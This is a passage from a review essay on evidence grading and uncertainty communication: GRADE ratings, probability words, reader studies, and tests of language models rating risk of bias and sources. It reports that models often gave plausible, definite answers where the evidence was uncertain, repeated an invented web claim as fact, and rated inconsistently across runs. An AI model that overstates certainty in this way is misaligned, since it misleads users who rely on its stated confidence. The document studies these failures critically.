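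These are good points, but much of the official wording has encouraged readers to treat the ratings as predictions. The US guidance that Gartlehner and colleagues tested defined strength of evidence partly as the likelihood that findings would remain stable. An older GRADE definition was similar. A 2018 Cochrane review, *Physical activity, diet and other behavioural interventions for improving cognition*, defines high quality to mean that "further research is very unlikely to change our confidence in the effect estimate".

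GRADE's newer wording describes how close the true effect is likely to be to the estimate and doesn't mention future research. But two reviews from the summer of 2026 still define the ratings by how likely further studies are to change the estimate: *Synergy or Dominance?*, on caffeine and carbohydrates in exercise, and *Effects of mindfulness-based digital health interventions on BMI and weight-related behaviours*. Their readers could reasonably treat a rating as a forecast.

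The newer wording also has testable consequences. *The Effectiveness of Therapeutic Exercise Interventions With Virtual Reality*, a review of rehabilitation after strokes, quotes the wording for the lowest rating, very low certainty, which says the true effect is "likely to be substantially different from the estimate". If so, large and careful trials should usually disagree with very-low-certainty estimates. The finding that 54% of such estimates stayed stable is only weak evidence against this, because the final results included the early trials.

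For a fair test, researchers would record a review's rating when it comes out, along with the exact claim rated, such as "balance classes prevent at least 10 injuries per 1,000 people". They would then wait for large trials with a low risk of bias and check the claim against those trials alone. They would allow for chance error in the new trials, and count a change in the estimate as a failure only if it put the effect on the wrong side of the claim's threshold.

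The sample would need to include observational evidence, which is scarce in Cochrane reviews, and it would need to be large. By the usual sample-size formula, distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 60% one takes about 80 claims at each grade, nearly five times the 17 high grades that Gartlehner and colleagues had.

Choosing the questions would be harder. Funders may pay for large trials mainly where early results look promising, and promising early results are often exaggerated. The low-rated claims that get tested would then fail more often than a random sample of low-rated claims, which would make GRADE look better than it is. Ideally, the trials would test low-rated claims picked at random, but that would be very expensive.

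The ratings should also have to predict the results of new trials better than the confidence interval alone does. The interval implies a rough probability that the effect is beyond the threshold, which in the balance-class example is about 82% if the trials are unbiased and nobody had a prior view of the effect. GRADE's raters add judgments about bias, indirectness and missing studies. If their ratings predicted no better than that probability, those judgments would add nothing to the forecast, although readers might still find the written reasons useful.

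## What do readers take from a grade or a hedged sentence?

Readers can misread even a well-chosen grade. Suppose analysts judge that a ceasefire is "likely" to hold, meaning 55% to 80%, and an aid agency's director must decide whether to send a convoy. She understands the word if she takes it to mean a probability in that range. She trusts the judgment appropriately if she relies on it about as much as the analysts' record justifies. She decides better if, over many such choices, she sends convoys at the right times more often than she would have without the label. Researchers have mostly measured understanding, and a format that improves understanding may not improve decisions.

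### Turning words into numbers

*Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) reports that nearly all intelligence organisations tie their probability words to published ranges. But the ranges help only if readers know them or look them up.

The largest test of such a scale comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90% and "unlikely" for those below 33%. For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) showed sentences from IPCC reports to people in 24 countries and collected almost 11,000 valid responses. Readers generally gave probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

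Some of the pull towards 50% comes from averaging. If a phrase stands for 95%, a reader can overshoot by at most 5 points but can undershoot by 95. When four readers in five say 95% and the fifth says 50%, the average is 86%, even though most of them understood the phrase correctly. But averaging can't explain why most people said about 70%.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) compares readers who could consult the IPCC's table with readers who saw the range in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". For the two most extreme terms, printing the range in the sentence raised the share of answers that matched the official meaning from 16% to 32% and from 19% to 37%. About two-thirds of the answers were still wrong, even though the sentence included the correct range. Some readers may have given their own opinion about heat waves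 instead of the IPCC's. Budescu also thinks the official ranges for the extreme terms are too narrow and too far from ordinary usage.

Readers did much better with the American intelligence scale. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from US intelligence reports. For each sentence, participants gave the lowest, highest and most likely probability that they thought the analysts had in mind. Wintle and colleagues then compared each reader's range with the official one:

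overlap = points that both ranges cover / points from the lowest end of either range to the highest

If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% and the official range is 5% to 20%, the two ranges overlap by 10 of the 19 points they cover together, or 53%. This measure gives low scores to readers who choose narrow ranges. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60% to 70% scores 40%, even though that range is inside the official 55% to 80%. The share of best guesses that fell inside the official range is easier to interpret.

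| Where readers could find the range | Average overlap | Best guesses inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a pop-up over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

More than half the people who had a link or a pop-up never used it. Among those who used it at least once, overlap rose only to 44% with the table and 49% with the pop-up, partly because they didn't use it for every sentence. An organisation that publishes its scale in an appendix should expect most readers to guess what the terms mean.

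Readers' estimates shifted less towards 50% here, and only for the extreme terms. On average, readers put "likely" at 73% and "unlikely" at 29%, both slightly further from 50% than the middle of the official range. They disagreed more about the negative terms, with a standard deviation in their best guesses of about 21 points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". Where either phrase would fit, "likely to hold" is probably a better choice than "unlikely to collapse".

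Medical terms can mislead by a much larger factor. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review of 24 such studies, found that people took "rare" to mean 10% on average. European medicine leaflets use "rare" for side effects that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 people, so a patient who reads it as 10% overestimates the risk at least a hundredfold.

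### Confidence levels are harder to read than probabilities

Ideally, a stated confidence level would change only the width of the range a reader puts around an estimate. If a reader takes "likely" to mean about 70%, they might allow for 65% to 75% when confidence is high and 50% to 90% when it is low, but their best estimate would stay at 70%.

Readers, even intelligence analysts, tend to treat a stated confidence level as part of the probability estimate. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two experiments with 481 and 624 participants, including 41 analysts in the first. The stated confidence level moved people's estimates up or down more than it changed the width of their ranges. Someone who makes this mistake might read "likely, with low confidence" as a 55% chance. If the writer had already lowered the estimate because a source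 was weak, the reader would be discounting that source a second time.

Irwin and Mandel asked participants for their best estimate of the probability meant by "likely" and by "unlikely", and later for the lowest and highest probabilities each word could mean. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the non-experts contradicted themselves, for example by giving a best estimate of 85% and a range of 60% to 80%. Most people in both groups found numbers more informative than words. Most non-experts also preferred numbers, but the analysts were about evenly split.

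Printing a numerical range fixes only part of this problem. Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, gave people descriptions of three overseas military operations and asked whether to approve or delay them. Ranges helped people interpret the probability words, whether they appeared in the text or in a separate table. They didn't help people interpret confidence, even when the width of the analyst's range varied with the confidence level.

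Telling readers where the analyst's uncertainty came from did help in one of the two experiments that tried it. With that information, the 510 participants' willingness to approve an operation corresponded better to the confidence level. This is one of the few results about decisions, but it shows only that people responded to the label as intended, not that the operations they approved would have gone better.

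### Do patients take "low certainty" to mean "does not work"?

A hedge can also sound like advice. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that probability words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers convey a probability more clearly than a recommendation. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier study in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of being effective as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a separate group gave the two phrases the same probability. GRADE's standard phrase for its lowest rating, "we are very uncertain", could easily put people off a treatment in the same way.

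*Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public* (Büchter, Betsch and colleagues, 2020) came closest to testing whether readers confuse doubt about a treatment with the treatment's failure. The researchers asked 1,633 Germans to imagine that they had tinnitus and had tried several treatments without success. Everyone then read about an invented drug, in versions that gave different reasons for doubt. One version gave three reasons: the studies were small, the participants had all worked in loud places, and the manufacturer had held back some of the results.

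Of the people who read that version, 47% said the drug may help and 37% said it was unclear whether it helps. The other 16% chose one of three remaining answers, including that the drug was proven to work, so at most about one reader in six took the doubts to mean that it doesn't work. With only two reasons for doubt, 56% chose "may help" and 29% chose "unclear". The extra reason seems to have moved people from "may help" to "unclear", which is roughly what it should do. Taking too little notice of the doubts was probably a more common mistake than concluding that the drug doesn't work. "Studies show" and "studies indicate" produced no detectable difference, and none of the versions meaningfully changed whether people intended to take the drug.

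An explicit label has a somewhat clearer effect. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about eye protection against covid-19. Compared with people who saw no rating, those who saw that the evidence was of "low" quality trusted the information slightly less (by 0.25 standard deviations) and thought eye protection slightly less effective (by 0.19). In the first of the two experiments, people who saw "low" still thought eye protection moderately effective, rating it 4.2 on a seven-point scale, against 4.6 for people who saw "high".

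The people who saw no rating responded much like those who saw a "high" rating. Readers seem to assume that evidence is good unless someone tells them otherwise, so leaving out a low rating can mislead them.

In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) found that GRADE's own wording did less well than everyday language. They analysed answers from 995 adults in the United States and Norway who had read about a trial of wearing glasses to prevent covid-19. The correct reading was that one should be more unsure than sure about the benefit. In the United States, 21% of readers got this right with no statement of certainty, 33% with GRADE's wording and 37% with everyday wording. In Norway the figures were 42%, 42% and 53%. Each of these groups had only 71 to 99 people, and the pooled results from both countries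 showed a clear benefit only for everyday wording.

About half of the participants also saw a margin of error, and 73% of those who saw it misread it. Adding it to the everyday wording led more readers to overstate the doubt by calling the evidence "very unsure". Numerical ranges can also understate doubt. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, people who saw a range around a current statistic thought it no more uncertain than people who saw the figure alone. People who read a verbal statement of uncertainty thought the statistic more uncertain than those who saw the range, by 0.58 standard deviations. So a range is a good way to define "likely" but a poor way to tell the public that a figure is uncertain.

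In the glasses experiment, Holst and colleagues found no effect of either wording on how much people thought glasses helped. But in Norway, GRADE's wording cut the share who would wear or recommend glasses during a surge in cases by about 16 percentage points, from 23%. In the United States, the share fell by 21 points, from 36%, but only when readers also saw the margin of error. Some people apparently take weak evidence as a reason not to use a treatment, even if they don't conclude that it fails. That may be sensible for an expensive drug with side effects, but it is less obviously sensible for a pair of glasses.

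All three research teams recruited members of the public, so their results can't show whether clinicians and guideline panels, who see GRADE ratings far more often, interpret them any better.

### What makes people believe an AI answer?

People who read AI answers usually see no grade, so they have to judge from the text whether an answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well 301 Americans could do this with answers from three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o). Each participant saw 40 exam or trivia questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

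Participants who read the models' usual explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, scored 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out useful information about which answers were likely to be right.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to chatbots doing better would guess too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

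In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They were more confident when the phrase expressed more certainty and when the explanation was longer. Explanations of about 64 to 115 words produced more confidence than ones of 24 to 34 words, which produced more than a bare statement of the answer and how sure the model was. The extra text didn't help participants spot errors. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

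Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that matching hedges to confidence would help, but the analysis only simulates a model that always does so. No participant used such a model, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to rely on its hedges or start to ignore them.

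Better estimates also didn't lead to better answers. On the exam questions, participants could give their own answer after seeing the model's, and they followed the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They had no better source, so knowing that an answer was doubtful helped them little.

A grade would be useful to a reader who can check answers. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are wrong and a user has time to look up 20. If she chooses them at random, she will find about 8 errors. If the model marks 20 answers as doubtful and 14 of those are wrong, she will find 14 by checking the marked ones. This works only if the labels lead people to check the doubtful answers, and labels can instead make people check less. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marks on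 single tokens (words or parts of words), on the relations that an answer asserts, and on the answer as a whole. Marks on relations made people click fewer links and search the web less, and these users said they relied more on the AI, including its uncertainty marks. Marks on tokens made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting errors.

Citations can likewise help or mislead. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which access to sources may have helped people identify wrong answers. But citations also increased trust when they supported the claim only weakly. A plausible reason is that people have to open a source to learn from it, but the citation can reassure them even if they don't. The same summary notes that explanations can make people rely more on AI advice without improving their decisions. Records of real conversations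 can't easily settle the matter, because they show what users typed next but rarely what they believed or did.

### Which formats have evidence behind them?

The best-supported feature is a numerical range printed next to the probability word every time it appears. It improved understanding in many countries and with two scales, while tables and pop-ups added little. The evidence that it improves decisions is much weaker.

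Research also supports labeling weak evidence as weak, since readers otherwise assume it is strong. Everyday wording seems better for the public than GRADE's phrases, though the direct comparison covers only one health question. There is a fairly good case for keeping explanations in AI answers short, because longer ones raised readers' confidence without improving their judgment. Giving the reason for a low rating looks promising, but the German readers mostly disregarded such reasons.

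Combining different kinds of information in one statement is riskier than it looks. Including a margin of error, for example, undid some of the benefit of plain wording. According to *There is life beyond the statistical significance*, Cochrane's recommended phrases combine certainty with the size of an effect. A review might conclude that a drug "probably reduces pain slightly", where "probably" describes the evidence and "slightly" describes the benefit. The experiments on GRADE's wording didn't test whether readers distinguish the two, and people who confuse confidence with probability may well confuse these too.

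None of these experiments tested an AI answer that gives each claim an evidence grade and a citation, and whose users could check the sources before making a decision that matters to them. The effect of months of use is also unknown. A reader who has seen "low certainty" on a thousand claims, most of which caused no trouble, may stop noticing the label.

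## Can AI systems grade other people's evidence?

Human reviewers can't keep up with grading all the studies and web pages that AI answers draw on, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. Most of their tests cover one small part of the job, judging whether a single trial is at risk of bias. Fewer cover whole bodies of evidence or the reliability of sources.

### Risk of bias in single trials

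Researchers usually test whether AI systems can grade evidence with RoB 2, Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool, which human reviewers find hard to apply consistently. A reviewer rates a trial as "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk" in each of five domains: randomization, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting. The trial's overall rating is usually that of its worst domain.

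Early models did badly at rating the risk of bias in trials. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 2 gave the same overall rating as Cochrane's reviewers for 41 of 100 trials, and Claude 3 did about as well. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (Rose, Bidonde and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o with an older Cochrane tool and showed it only the methods section of each trial. GPT-4o matched the published rating for 38 of 75 trials.

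In *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026) took one trial from each of 50 published meta-analyses and compared the original reviewers' ratings with those of ChatGPT-o3, a 2025 model, and a third set from a new panel. The panel's three members, who hadn't seen the original ratings, rated each trial separately and then settled their differences by discussion.

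| Pair | Median kappa (five domains and overall rating) | Kappa for the overall rating | Same overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and panel | 0.33 | 0.23 | 46% |
| Original reviewers and panel | 0.28 | 0.36 | 54% |
| Model and original reviewers | 0.14 | 0.14 | 36% |

The model was slightly closer to the panel than the original reviewers were when measured by the medians, but further away on the overall rating, which is what most readers of a review look at. Neither difference is reliable with only 50 trials.

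The model was stricter than the original reviewers, though. It rated 17 trials as high risk, while the panel rated 11 and the original reviewers six. The model and the original reviewers each caught five of the panel's 11 high-risk trials, but the model also flagged 12 others, and the original reviewers only one. A review team that used the model as a screen would have had to check 17 trials and would still have missed six of the panel's 11.

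Gandhi and colleagues mainly blame their own prompt, which told the model to judge only what the article reported. The panel also looked up the trials in public registries, where researchers record their plans in advance. When an article left something out, the panel could sometimes confirm that the researchers had done it properly, but the model marked the trial down.

Missing documents may not fully explain why models' ratings differ from human ones. In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) tested four models from the spring of 2025, which also flagged too many problems. The models failed to retrieve public protocols, even when told to and even after correctly identifying the registration numbers. But when the researchers replaced ChatGPT-o3's rating of selective reporting with the human one wherever the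 protocol was unavailable, its agreement on the overall rating hardly changed.

On other tasks, models grade too generously. GPT-4o rated 30 of the 75 trials in its test as high risk, while the human reviewers rated 53 that way. A scoping review, *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, describes two studies in which models scored clinical guidelines on a standard quality checklist. The models' scores were higher than people's by an average of 12.5% in one study and by 22 to 60 percentage points, depending on the domain, in the other. When details were missing, the models tended to score the guideline as if it had met the standard. Van Gelder feared that tired human graders would make a similar mistake with intelligence reports.

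So anyone correcting for a model's strictness has to measure it on the same task with the same prompt. A correction based on trials could make the scores for guidelines less accurate.

### What if the human ratings are wrong?

A kappa of 0.14 sounds terrible, but it has to be judged against what a good model could score. Suppose that half of a set of trials really are at high risk, and that every human reviewer classifies 70% of trials correctly, with independent errors. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

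0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Chance agreement is 50%, so their kappa is (0.58 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.16. A model that was always right would agree with a reviewer on 70% of trials, which gives a kappa of only 0.40. The model would appear to be wrong on the other 30%, but the mistakes would all be the reviewer's.

As it happens, 0.16 is the kappa that Minozzi and colleagues measured among experienced reviewers using RoB 2. Sahu (2026), in *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, cites it in a letter criticising the Claude 2 study for treating Cochrane's ratings as the right answers. (Published ratings usually come from at least two reviewers, so a perfect model could probably score somewhat above 0.40 against them.)

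Nyrhi and colleagues compared their four models' RoB 2 ratings of 100 trials with the published ratings and got kappas of 0.06 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.16 that another human reviewer might have scored. All four confidence intervals include both zero and 0.16, so any of these models could be no better than chance or about as good as a typical reviewer.

The panel in Gandhi and colleagues' study allows a fairer comparison because it judged both the model and the original reviewers by the same standard. On the overall rating, the original reviewers did better than the model, 0.36 against 0.23. The panel was also a steadier reference than a single reviewer would have been, since its members' kappa with one another was 0.56 before any discussion.

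A model can also be checked against itself, without human ratings. Nyrhi and colleagues ran every model twice on the same trials, and on RoB 2 the kappas between the two runs ranged from 0.34 to 0.52. Errors by human reviewers can't explain that inconsistency. Running a model several times and taking its most common answer should remove some of the noise, but it can't remove an error that the model makes every time. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues did this with three runs of Claude 2, and the resulting answers still agreed with human reviewers only 41% of the time.

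Results for newer models look better. *The Systematic Assessment of GPT 5 versus Expert reviewers (SAGE) study* (Pietrancosta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 Pro outperformed people at assessing risk of bias but did worse at screening full articles. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, three models matched human ratings of randomization and selective reporting about 93% to 98% of the time after the researchers merged the three possible ratings into two. The models were much less accurate at giving the exact rating. High agreement on two categories is also easy to achieve when most trials belong in the same one.

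Simpler tools may also help. The four models that scored 0.06 to 0.13 on RoB 2 scored 0.27 to 0.39 on the older Cochrane tool, though on different trials. In *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models*, Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues (2026) tested four models on ROBUST-RCT, a new tool designed to be easier to use. The models' agreement with a human consensus ranged from 0.46 to 0.69, but on only nine trials and by a more forgiving measure than kappa.

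*Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) points out that researchers usually treat the checklist as fixed, and asks whether clearer or simpler items would make people and models agree more. If a person and a model disagree because a question is ambiguous, rewriting the question seems better than retraining either of them. Higher agreement wouldn't prove that the new checklist is better at detecting bias.

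### Should a model apply the rules or only answer the questions?

RoB 2 has 22 "signalling questions", such as whether participants knew which treatment they were getting, and a decision map for each domain that turns the reviewer's answers into a rating. A model can therefore do both steps, or it can answer the questions and leave ordinary software to apply the map.

*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on about 200 trials. The table shows how often each method matched the experts' rating for a domain.

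| Model | Software applies the rules to the model's answers | Model chooses the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69% | 64% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 61% |
| Qwen3 32B | 58% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% | 37% |
| GPT 5.1 | 55% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51% | 51% |

The rules helped three of the open models a lot. They helped the Gemini and Claude models by three to five points and made almost no difference to the other two.

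The smaller gains need confirmation, because another table in the same paper contradicts them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two methods gave the same rating 88% of the time, so exactly one of them could have been right in at most 12% of cases. In the other table, exactly one was right in 29% of cases, and it was usually the model's own choice.

Huang and colleagues emphasise that only 45% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's assessments followed the rules at every step, which they call a catastrophic compounding of errors. This figure measures consistency with the rules, not accuracy, and much of the shortfall arises because slips accumulate over five domains. If a model's rating fits its own answers in 87.6% of domains, and its slips are independent, it will get through all five without a slip in 0.876⁵ = 52% of assessments. Software that applies the map never slips in this way, which is a good reason to use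 it even if the gain in accuracy turns out to be small.

They also tested whether models could quote the evidence behind a rating, using trials that experts had rated with the older tool. Up to 48% of all answers were "blind guesses", meaning that the rating was right but the quoted passage didn't match the one the experts had chosen. The test for a match was strict, requiring an overlap score of at least 0.8 out of 1. For Gemini 3 Flash, lowering the threshold to 0.1 cut the rate of blind guesses from 46% to 3%, so many of these answers probably rested on a longer, shorter or neighbouring passage.

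Even when a model quoted nearly the same passage as the experts, it gave a different rating in 19% to 40% of cases. Models evidently find the right passage more easily than they judge how much it matters.

### From trials to GRADE ratings

A GRADE rating depends on much more than the risk of bias. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) describes URSE, a program that automates an adapted version of the whole procedure. On 115 Cochrane reviews, its ratings agreed with those of human evaluators 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44.

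The accuracy of the separate parts was 97% for the number of participants, 98% for the quality of the review's methods, 90% for inconsistency and 73% for risk of bias. If errors in the four parts were independent and any one of them spoiled the final rating, the overall figure would be

0.97 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.73 = 0.62

which is very close to what URSE achieved. On the same assumptions, perfect judgments of bias would raise it to 86%, and perfecting the other three parts would raise it only to 73%. So better reading of individual trials would probably help a program like this most.

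Fixed rules can do much better when people supply the difficult judgments. Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence*, wrote decision rules for three GRADE domains and applied them to 374 comparisons of treatments. Each study's risk of bias was an input to the rules, and two reviewers had already judged how directly each study addressed the question. The rules' overall rating matched the reviewers' consensus in every comparison with a single study and in 96% of those with more than one.

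That result is less impressive than it sounds, because 292 of the comparisons included only one study, and inconsistency requires at least two. The reviewers also saw the program's suggested rating before giving their own, so they could simply confirm it. A stricter test would have the reviewers give their ratings before seeing the program's suggestion.

The GRADE Working Group is building an official tool on similar lines. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes GRADErater, which applies explicit decision rules to each domain. The developers derived the rules from official guidance and had GRADE experts validate them. The first version is online, but the developers are still evaluating it and will revise it before seeking the group's formal approval. Despite the article's title, the core of the tool is a set of rules that anyone can inspect, and the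 developers plan to add generative AI later.

Rules give the same evidence the same rating every time, and a reader who disagrees with a rating can find the step that produced it. But a bad rule also produces consistent errors. For example, the rule that rates evidence down whenever I² reaches 50% penalises large, precise trials whose results hardly differ. A good model making an open-ended judgment might avoid that mistake by looking at the actual estimates, but its rating of the same evidence might also change from one run to the next.

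Neither approach removes the choices that a person has to make first. Guyatt (2026), in *GRADE Meets AI*, lists many that the reviewer must specify or check, including:

- the population, treatment, comparison and outcomes
- where the baseline risk comes from
- the threshold for each outcome, such as the smallest difference that patients would care about
- whether an estimate is close enough to zero to rate the claim of "little or no effect" instead
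- which statistical model to use for pooling the trials
- how much of the evidence must come from high-risk studies before the rating drops
- which subgroups to compare, and which of them should benefit more

The threshold alone can change the conclusion, as it did for the balance classes. An AI system that chose its own threshold could report either an important benefit or little to no benefit from the same trials without making a mistake. Guyatt wants the AI to justify all its key decisions so that a person can check them, and thinks the person will need a deep understanding of GRADE. That requirement is realistic for a guideline panel, but not for someone who asks a chatbot about back pain.

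### Can models reach the same conclusions as expert reviewers?

One can also skip the rating procedure and test whether a model draws the same conclusions as experts from the same studies. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) turned findings from 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions about how an outcome differs between two treatments. The model reads the studies that the reviewers relied on and chooses "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

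DeepSeek V3, the best of 24 models, matched the reviewers' answer 62% of the time, and GPT-4.1 matched it 60% of the time. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Models with extra medical training did no better than the general models they were built from, and usually did worse.

The models' accuracy rose with each step in the reviewers' GRADE rating, from very low to high. Models did worst on questions whose correct answer was "uncertain effect", because they tended to give a plausible, definite answer instead. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models, unlike human experts, lack scepticism towards weak evidence. Telling the models to consider each study's design and assign it an evidence grade didn't remove the pattern.

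Reluctance to say "uncertain" is a weakness in a system meant to grade evidence. But the rising accuracy is weaker support for the conclusion than it looks, because nobody gave the questions to a second group of experts. When the evidence is poor, the choice between "no difference" and "uncertain effect" is often hard to make, and another review team might also have chosen differently. The models may also have had less to read than the reviewers, since they had the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles and just the abstracts of the rest.

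The results also depended heavily on whether the studies agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study on its own pointed to the reviewers' answer, and 41% of the time when none did. A review can differ from all its studies for two reasons, which the 41% figure doesn't separate. Five trials may each report a benefit but be distrusted by the reviewers, or five trials may each be too small to show a benefit that becomes clear when their results are pooled. A model that gets the first case wrong gives the studies too much weight, while one that gets the second wrong has failed to do a statistical calculation that software could do for it.

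### Do models weigh sources as the Admiralty Code would?

Medical reviewers choose their studies before they grade them, but an AI system that searches the web has to decide which pages deserve any weight. This is closer to the problem the Admiralty Code was meant to solve.

Iceland provided a good test in 2026, before a referendum on whether to resume talks about joining the European Union. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a publicly funded service that answers questions about the EU. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from an archive of expert-written articles and once from the open web. Five experts then reviewed the answers and flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

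The experts flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web-based answers they reviewed (35%), nearly always because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged articles from the archive far less often, and only for being out of date. The model answered more questions with web search, but when the archive had nothing suitable, it declined to answer, much as a careful officer would write F6.

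In the code's terms, the experts were mostly judging the letter. A partisan website can be right about the date of a vote, just as an E source can send a report that deserves a 1, so the 35% isn't an error rate. But it does mean readers often couldn't rely on the citation as a reason to believe the answer. They also couldn't tell from the text which answers had this problem, because they couldn't judge whether a web-based answer's sources were sound from how fluent it was or how well it fitted the question.

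The service instructed the model to prefer reputable sources and to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites. In a separate experiment, adding a list of trusted domains to the prompt raised the share of citations to those domains from 12% to only 21%. Some of the other 79% were no doubt good pages that weren't on the list, and the trusted sites may have had nothing on some questions. But none of the model's 287 web-based answers cited Iceland's public broadcaster, the country's most widely used news source.

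A single unreliable page can mislead a model. Einarsson and colleagues mention a journalist who published an invented claim on a personal page and saw mainstream AI assistants repeat it as fact within a day. Under the Admiralty Code, an unconfirmed claim from an unknown website would start at F6, and copies on other sites wouldn't improve the number because they all have the same origin.

In the Icelandic study, nobody asked the model to assign codes, so it may be better at grading sources than at choosing them. The coastguard example could be used to test this directly. A model would read the watchman's report about the *Petrel* twice, once with his record given as nine correct reports out of eleven and once as two out of eleven, and only the letter should change. It would then read the fisherman's story, first as something he saw and then as something he heard from the watchman in the pub,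 and only the first version should raise the number to 1.

The model should also have to estimate how likely the landing is, from a prompt that doesn't mention codes. It might grade the pub story correctly when asked to, but still count it as a second witness when estimating that likelihood.

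## Can an AI system grade the support for its own claims?

When a chatbot grades its own answer, it has also written the claim and picked the source, and "how well supported is this?" can mean several things. Suppose it writes that balance classes may prevent injuries from falls, and links to a review. A user might want to know:

- How likely is the claim to be true? The answer is a probability, and the facts eventually show how good it was.
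- How strong is the world's evidence on the question, whether or not the chatbot looked at it? This is GRADE's question, and the answer is a level such as "low".
- Does the linked review support the sentence? The answer is yes, no or partly, and anyone who opens the page can check it.

The answers can differ. The review may support the sentence word for word even though its trials are poor, and a well-established fact may come with a link to an unrelated page. A chatbot that is good at one of these tasks may be bad at the others, so each task needs its own test.

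### Can models state how strong the evidence is?

In June 2026, Tayebi Arasteh tested whether 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, could grade the support for medical claims. The models had between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters. The study used 20,611 claims, each with one of four grades from high to very low, and set aside 3,093 for testing. Each model received a claim and had to reply with a grade.

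The stated grades were no better than chance. The typical model was right 22% of the time, compared with 25% for picking at random, and the correlation between its grades and the correct ones was −0.03. Giving the models eight graded examples beforehand raised the correlation only to 0.08. Six of the 22 models gave nearly everything the same grade or ignored the format, so the 22% and −0.03 figures come from the other 16.

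Tayebi Arasteh also trained a linear classifier to predict a claim's grade from a model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it reads the claim. The classifier, which uses weighted sums of these numbers, reached a median AUROC of 71.8.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was used earlier to measure how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Here it is given on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For the grade "low", it is the probability that a randomly chosen low-graded claim gets a higher score for "low" than a randomly chosen claim with another grade. For example, if two low-graded claims score 0.8 and 0.4 and three other claims score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six ways to pair a low-graded claim with another claim. The low-graded claim scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83. The 71.8 is an average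 over the four grades.

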